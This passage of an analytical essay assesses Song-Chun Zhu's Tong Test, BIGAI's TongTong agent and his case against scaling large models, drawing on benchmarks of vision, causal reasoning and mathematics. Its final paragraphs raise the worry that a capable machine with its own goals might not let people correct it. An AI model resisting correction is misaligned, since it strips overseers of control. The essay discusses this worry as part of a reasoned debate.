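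The suitcase task may have changed in a similar way. The ranking covers four occasions, from a family trip to a spring picnic. Each item is worth a different number of points, and a formula converts the total into a score out of 100. A human marker might give a suitcase with a few sensible items a much higher score than the formula would.

If details like these can move a score from around 30 to 3, they could shift a machine's assigned age by years. The age would be meaningful only if children had taken the same version of the test under the same marking rules.

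### Beijing's formulas

Like the public ranking, the Beijing standard combines the eight scores into one, but it deducts for uneven performance. It takes the average and subtracts a penalty, which testers can set, times the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. With a penalty of 1, model 1 gets 0.172, model 2 gets 0.108, and the children would get about 0.55.

The penalty makes sense in principle, because a general agent should cope with whatever turns up. An agent that packs suitcases brilliantly but can't clean a room deserves a lower score than its average. But the formula can also lower an agent's score when the agent improves. If model 1 learned to pack every suitcase perfectly and stayed the same at everything else, its score would fall from 0.172 to 0.097. Giving extra weight to an agent's worst tasks would reward breadth without this side effect.

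A second formula scores how well the agent generates its own tasks, the ability Zhu cares about most. Half the score depends on how many types of task the agent completes without instructions. The other half depends on how closely its tasks resemble a list of real household needs, which software judges by comparing the wording.

Because the software averages the resemblance over the whole list, it can rank a vague goal above a specific task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the list consists of cleaning, tidying and safety, all weighted equally. Mopping up spilled milk might resemble them by 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, an average of 0.43. "Looking after the home" is hardly a task, but it might resemble each by 0.5 and so score higher. The standard gives no results for this formula. The public ranking includes some tidying without instructions, but combines it with ordinary tidying in a single score.

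### Can a machine have a mental age?

A mental age is useful for children because their abilities tend to grow together. If a child can retell a story and button a coat, an adult can guess many of the child's other abilities, though only roughly. Peng, He and colleagues report a consistency of 0.965 out of 1 for their questionnaire, but long questionnaires score highly on this measure. With 124 items, that score corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.18 between two behaviours.

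Machines acquire abilities in a different order from children. A large model could count to ten long before it could put a toy back on a shelf. Peng, He and colleagues therefore left out the tasks that any computer can do easily. Their choice is reasonable, but it biases the scale towards tasks that are easy for children and hard for machines. A large model will get a lower age on this scale than it would on the full list, even though its abilities are the same.

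Ben Goertzel, a longtime AGI researcher and head of the company SingularityNET, objected to relying on any single test. He called the Tong Test "fairly reasonable", as Mindplex reported in *The Tong test for AGI* (2023), but thought it measured human-like AGI rather than AGI in general. He welcomed shared tests as tools for developers, but believed that general intelligence has many dimensions and that no instrument can measure it the way a thermometer measures temperature.

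Goertzel has himself proposed testing machines on tasks suited to young children. In 2009, he and Vladimir Bugaj outlined an "AGI preschool" for evaluating early systems. According to *Paper Summary*, an online review of their proposal, the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, was too hard for this purpose because it requires an adult's knowledge. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), a roadmap that Goertzel co-wrote, also drew on developmental psychology.

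The original Tong Test partly meets his objection by reporting six numbers. An age throws that advantage away.

BIGAI's other experiments support Goertzel's point. In *Automatic Cognitive Task Generation for In-Situ Evaluation of Embodied Agents*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) sent an agent through ten scenes it had never seen and generated 87,876 tasks from what it recorded. They then gave a sample of 848 to eight models and seven people. The people averaged 75 out of 100 and OpenAI's o3 averaged 68. In the household ranking, o3 scores 23, so how close it comes to human performance depends heavily on which tasks the testers pick.

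People were far better than the models at naming objects and at judging whether something was in the agent's view, but every model beat them at counting objects in mirrors. Many people had overlooked the instruction to count only reflections, and the right answer was often zero because most scenes contained no mirror.

TongTong has no score in any of these papers, in either of BIGAI's rankings or in the Beijing standard. This is strange, since BIGAI built its household test around the figure of a child. A score would need careful interpretation, because the virtual town where BIGAI trained TongTong 3.0 sounds very much like TongSIM. TongTong may therefore have had practice in the simulator that the large models did not, and a fair comparison would need homes that are new to all of them.

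## Is Zhu right that scaling large models will not lead to general intelligence?

Zhu's case against large models doesn't depend on TongTong. He could be right about them even if his agent's claimed age is too high, and TongTong could still do well if large models reached AGI first. He has argued against them since ChatGPT set off the current boom at the end of 2022. Xiao Jing (2026) recalls in *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏*, an interview for Tencent Technology, that in early 2024 Zhu compared large models to climbing Everest and AGI to a trip to the moon, which a climber gets slightly closer to with every step but never reaches.

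Zhu's comparison assumes what he needs to show, because nobody knows yet whether scaling can lead to AGI. But he also makes four arguments, about grounding, causes, goals and architecture, and some have held up better than others.

### Words without a world

*Brain in a Vat*, which Zhu wrote with two colleagues in 2023, is named after a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In it, a computer sends a disembodied brain signals that make it feel as if it is eating, working and talking as usual. The brain can say "cup", but it has never encountered a cup, so in Putnam's view its word doesn't refer to one. Zhu and his colleagues think a large model is in the same position. It has learned which words tend to follow which, and it can explain a word only with more words. A child who picks up a cup feels its weight and the warmth of the tea, and learns that drinking ends thirst.

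To illustrate the point, the researchers let two GPT-4 sessions talk to each other, starting from "It is hot today". They were soon thanking each other repeatedly. This is weak evidence about grounding, since two polite strangers with nothing to discuss might do much the same.

Putnam's story also raises a problem for TongTong. The brain in his story, unlike a chatbot, lives in a convincing simulated world where it can act. So does TongTong, and the milk TongTong spills is simulated too. If a simulation can't connect words to things, TongTong's words are no better connected to things than a chatbot's. Yet the paper recommends a realistic "metaverse" as the place for agents to learn what objects are.

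That recommendation makes sense if the argument is about learning. An agent in a simulated kitchen can try something and see what happens, which nobody can do by reading. Models without such practice should then be bad at seeing, handling objects and noticing the effects of their own actions. Large models are less cut off from the world than in 2023, because they also learn from pictures, and as coding agents they run programs and read the errors. But the prediction that they would be bad at seeing has held up well.

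*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and close variants of a question, their average fell to 86 percent. Part of the drop comes from the stricter scoring itself, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time would get four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time if its errors were random.

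Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had failed in a trial, so it overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of vision. It includes only questions that three people all answered correctly from the picture, and it leaves out those that models had already mastered. GPT-6 Astra did best of the eight models tested, answering 65.6 percent of the remaining 2,876 questions correctly in at least one of three tries. It got 27.5 percent on counting. Because the test leaves out questions that models had mastered, these scores are a poor guide to how well models see in general.

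Models are also improving in these weak areas. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 10.7 percent on counting. It scored 38 percent on recognising things like colours and actions, compared with 67 percent for GPT-6 Astra. If the researchers used older models for the screening, that may have inflated this gain, but such progress is what supporters of scaling would expect.

Comparisons with children are rarer. For *Easy for Children, Hard for AI*, Liu, Wu and colleagues made 5,346 picture questions like those in nursery workbooks, such as which shape lies on top or which basket a line leads to. On a sample of 500, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 44.6 percent right and GPT-4o 37.4 percent. Two five-year-olds, accompanied by their parents, both answered 96 of 100 questions correctly. Two children are a tiny sample, and newer models may have closed much of the gap.

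Liu and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on about 3,700 of the questions, and its accuracy on the test questions rose from 33 to 52 percent, above Gemini's. Lack of practice therefore explains some of the failures, but it is hard to say how much, because most of the pictures came from 86 templates and the model may have partly learned the templates.

In *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent that tutors children can imitate a child of a given age. They adapted ten kinds of task from a standard children's intelligence test to a web browser, and told each agent to act as if it were 7, 10, 13 or 16. Simply naming an age had little effect. GPT-5.4 earned 53 percent of the possible marks as a seven-year-old and 52 percent as a sixteen-year-old.

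GPT-5.4 scored about 4.5 standard deviations above the average sixteen-year-old in working memory and 2.5 above in language, but 3.2 below in visual and abstract reasoning and 2.1 below in speed. Its overall IQ was 103, so the total alone would suggest an ordinary teenager. These differences are approximate because the norms come from children who took a different version of the tasks.

BIGAI's tests in a simulated home fit this pattern, since no large model scored above 25 out of 100. Tests on real robots would be even better. Zhu told Xiao Jing that robots had clearly improved in the past few years, but a robot can get better at walking or gripping without the model that controls it understanding the kitchen any better. For now, lack of contact with the world seems to limit large models a good deal in seeing and much less in subjects they can learn from text.

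### Cause and effect

In a speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, Zhu called large language models statistical pattern-matching tools without real understanding, reasoning or causal cognition. The evidence for this view in *Brain in a Vat* dates from 2023. GPT-4 guessed the answer to a problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad, but its proof was wrong. On a test of inferring causes from correlations, with everyday meaning removed, it scored 29, while uniform random guessing scored 20. GPT-4 also did well in subjects like history and biology but badly in mathematics and physics, which the paper suggests is a sign of cramming.

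That explanation no longer holds. Kelly and colleagues cite AI-assisted, machine-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, and a formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in the proof checker Lean. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis itself since 1859. AI helped to prove it in November 2026, and could not have crammed the proof because none existed.

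New theorems also answer part of the sceptical case in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which argues that benchmarks are poor evidence of general ability. Its main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software. Models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Leading models scored above 70 percent on this benchmark, but comparable models scored only about 23 percent on another test when that test was released. The criticism of SWE-bench Verified is fair, but it matters less now that models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

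Still, proving a theorem is different from finding a cause. *Brain in a Vat* describes a better test of causal reasoning, which the psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel devised for children. A machine lights up and makes a sound when a child puts certain objects, called "blickets", on it. The children try different combinations, and the children who do well choose trials that quickly show which objects are blickets. Language models of the time did no better than chance on a computer version.

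Debugging a program has the same structure as the blicket game. The programmer changes one thing, runs the program and sees whether the fault is still there. A model that completes a day's programming has to do this many times. Experiments are easier in software than in the physical world, because a computer can repeat them exactly and report the results in text. So the claim that large models can't learn causes from experiments looks wrong for software, but it is still an open question for physical problems such as a leaking tap.

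### Who sets the goals?

In his January 2025 interview with Yuan, Zhu used a Chinese expression for someone who sees what needs doing without being told. A chatbot lacks this quality because it waits for a prompt.

Companies have good reason to sell assistants that wait for instructions, so the waiting reflects product design more than the limits of the models. Coding agents already set many smaller goals to reach one that a person has given them. BIGAI's own ValuePlanner goes further, since its language model proposes the goals itself. People supplied the values behind those goals, but TongTong's developers could program its preferences too.

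The remaining disagreement is largely about how to define AGI. Zhu would not count an AI as AGI if it could do every job in the economy but only on request. He can define the term that way, but then scaling could transform the world without ever producing what he calls AGI.

His requirement that an AGI handle unlimited tasks has a similar effect. *Brain in a Vat* argues that if an agent isn't generally intelligent after N tasks, there is no reason to think task N + 1 will make it so. The same reasoning would show that no number of grains of sand makes a heap. The paper says it isn't asking for omnipotence, but under its argument no list of achievements could count against Zhu, and the Tong Test couldn't show that TongTong has succeeded.

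### What more data can't buy

Zhu's most fundamental argument is about architecture. He told Xiao Jing that different species have different cognitive architectures, and that no amount of data or training will take an animal beyond the limits of its own. He also compared scaling to giving a student piles of exam papers in advance, which won't make the student generally capable without a structure of knowledge and the ability to think. He thinks large models lack a stable model of the world, a causal mechanism, and a system of goals and values.

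The principle is right, since no amount of text would teach a pocket calculator French. But it doesn't establish where the limits of a large model lie, and attempts to locate them have a poor record. *Brain in a Vat* reports that accuracy fell almost to zero on large multiplications and logic puzzles, and that larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks. GPT-4 solved between 29 and 45 percent of the hardest problems in a well-known mathematics collection, depending on the method. Three years later, mathematics no longer looks like the limit of what large models can do.

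A defender of Zhu might rightly say that the models behind these successes are not just large. Developers also reward them for correct solutions, give them time to reason and connect them to tools such as proof checkers. If scaling means only adding data, parameters and computing power, Zhu's prediction may well be correct.

Xiao Jing says, however, that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are still investing in large models because they see plenty of room for improvement beyond scale, through better architectures, better reasoning and a closer combination of text with images and other inputs. The dispute is whether developers can keep adding what is missing to large models or have to start again from a cognitive architecture with values. The evidence so far favours the companies, because the additions have worked so well in mathematics and programming.

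The mathematical results don't refute Zhu's point about small data, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show that a model learns efficiently. Large models are still far from general intelligence if it includes the ability to learn from little data. But if learning from little data is only a more efficient way to reach general intelligence, large models may get there first by using more data.

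In July 2026 Zhu named another limit, social intelligence, which includes guessing intentions, reading between the lines and understanding responsibilities. Xiao Jing reports that Zhu considers it the last barrier to AGI and thinks every current large model fails at it completely.

"Blank" is too harsh even for the models in Zhu's own 2023 paper. In one example there, ChatGPT got one of two versions of a question right. In the first, Natalie puts a ring in box A and leaves, and somebody moves it to box B. ChatGPT correctly answered that she would look in box A. In the second, Natalie never leaves the room, and ChatGPT wrongly gave the same answer.

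### Useful tools and what would count against Zhu

Zhu accepts that large models are useful for conversation, writing and help with code, but he told Xiao Jing that a useful tool need not be AGI or lead to it. He said developers must still deal with accuracy, long-term planning, checking of results, cost and responsibility before agents can do real work. The inconsistent answers that Kelly and colleagues found support his point about accuracy, though the day-long software tasks are evidence against his point about planning.

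Zhu's reply is reasonable, but he needs to say which abilities he would count as more than a tool. If he calls every new ability just another tool, no new ability could show that he is wrong.

It should count against Zhu's view if a robot controlled by a large model could keep a home it had never seen safe and tidy for a week. Its owners would ask only for that, and its developers could not write household rules for it in advance. The robot would have to notice spills, learn to use an unfamiliar appliance in a few tries and leave the sleeping cat alone, as reliably as a six-year-old. Success would undermine Zhu's arguments about grounding, causes and goals.

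BIGAI could run an easier test now by putting the large models of late 2026 through its simulated home without training them for it. If they scored much higher than the models of 2025, it would be hard to blame the earlier scores on the architecture. If the scores stayed near 25 while the same models proved theorems, Zhu would have the best evidence yet for his view.

Outside opinion on Zhu's approach is mostly about its promise. The subheading of Chang Che's 2025 profile in The Guardian suggested that Zhu "might hold the key to who wins the global AI race". According to a passage quoted in the forum thread *Guardian article on Song-Chun Zhu*, some American experts shared his doubts about large models and had become more vocal as progress slowed and GPT-5 disappointed. That talk of a slowdown looks premature after large models' results in mathematics in 2026.

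Someone can agree with Zhu's criticism without accepting his alternative. *Why machines will still not rule the world* argues that AI itself has limits, which would presumably apply to TongTong too. Xiao Jing leaves open whether Zhu has shown foresight or made an academic bet that still needs testing, and notes that TongTong is not yet a self-supporting business.

### Is scaling an American story?

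Zhu also has a political argument. As Yuan reported in January 2025, Zhu thinks an American narrative presents data, computing power and chips as barriers that other countries can't overcome. In his view, this discourages their companies and draws investment to the United States, which widens the gap. In his 2026 speech, he attributed the narrative to a trio of Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington.

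He believes the result is a bubble, in which investors pay too much too early for an immature technology. In his account, the US government tolerates this because the data centres, power supply and talent will stay in America after the crash, as the fibre-optic cables did after the dot-com boom.

Some of this may be true, but none of it shows that scaling will fail. People who profit from a prediction can still be right. The dot-com crash is an awkward example for Zhu, because the internet went on to do much of what its promoters had promised. Share prices can't settle the argument either way. In July 2026 Zhu took the fall in technology shares as a sign that he was being proved right, but in November Anthropic had the largest stock-market launch on record.

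BIGAI benefits from its own story that China needs an independent route to AGI. Zhu doesn't apply it consistently. Although he advocates small data, he told Yuan that China's large population was an advantage because it supplied massive data for training models. His practical warnings are sounder. He told Xiao Jing that chips matter, but that a country that buys them in bulk without good uses for them will waste its money.

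### Extinction as marketing

In the same speech, Zhu said that talk of human extinction is largely a marketing strategy for some AI start-ups, which attract capital more easily when their technology sounds more powerful and dangerous. His main example was Anthropic, which he accused of withholding its Mythos 5 model as too dangerous while preparing to sell shares, a practice he said the industry calls "Oppenheimer-style marketing". He added that AI safety and regulation do matter, but objected to inflating the problem into the end of humanity.

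The incentive Zhu describes is real, but companies can also profit from true warnings. Elsewhere in the speech, he treats Anthropic's models as a serious matter. He says that in June 2026 the US government told the company to suspend foreign access to Mythos 5 and another model on national security grounds, and he presents this as an event of far-reaching importance. A model could threaten a country's security without threatening human survival, but then Zhu's charge applies only to warnings about extinction, and he needs an argument that extinction is unlikely.

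People with no company to promote share the worry, which marketing doesn't explain. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. That year he and Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 1960, long before AI start-ups existed, Norbert Wiener published his warning about machines that people can't easily interfere with.

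Their concern raises the question of whether a capable machine with its own goals would let people correct it. Zhu can't dismiss that question as advertising, even though the concern doesn't prove that extinction is likely.
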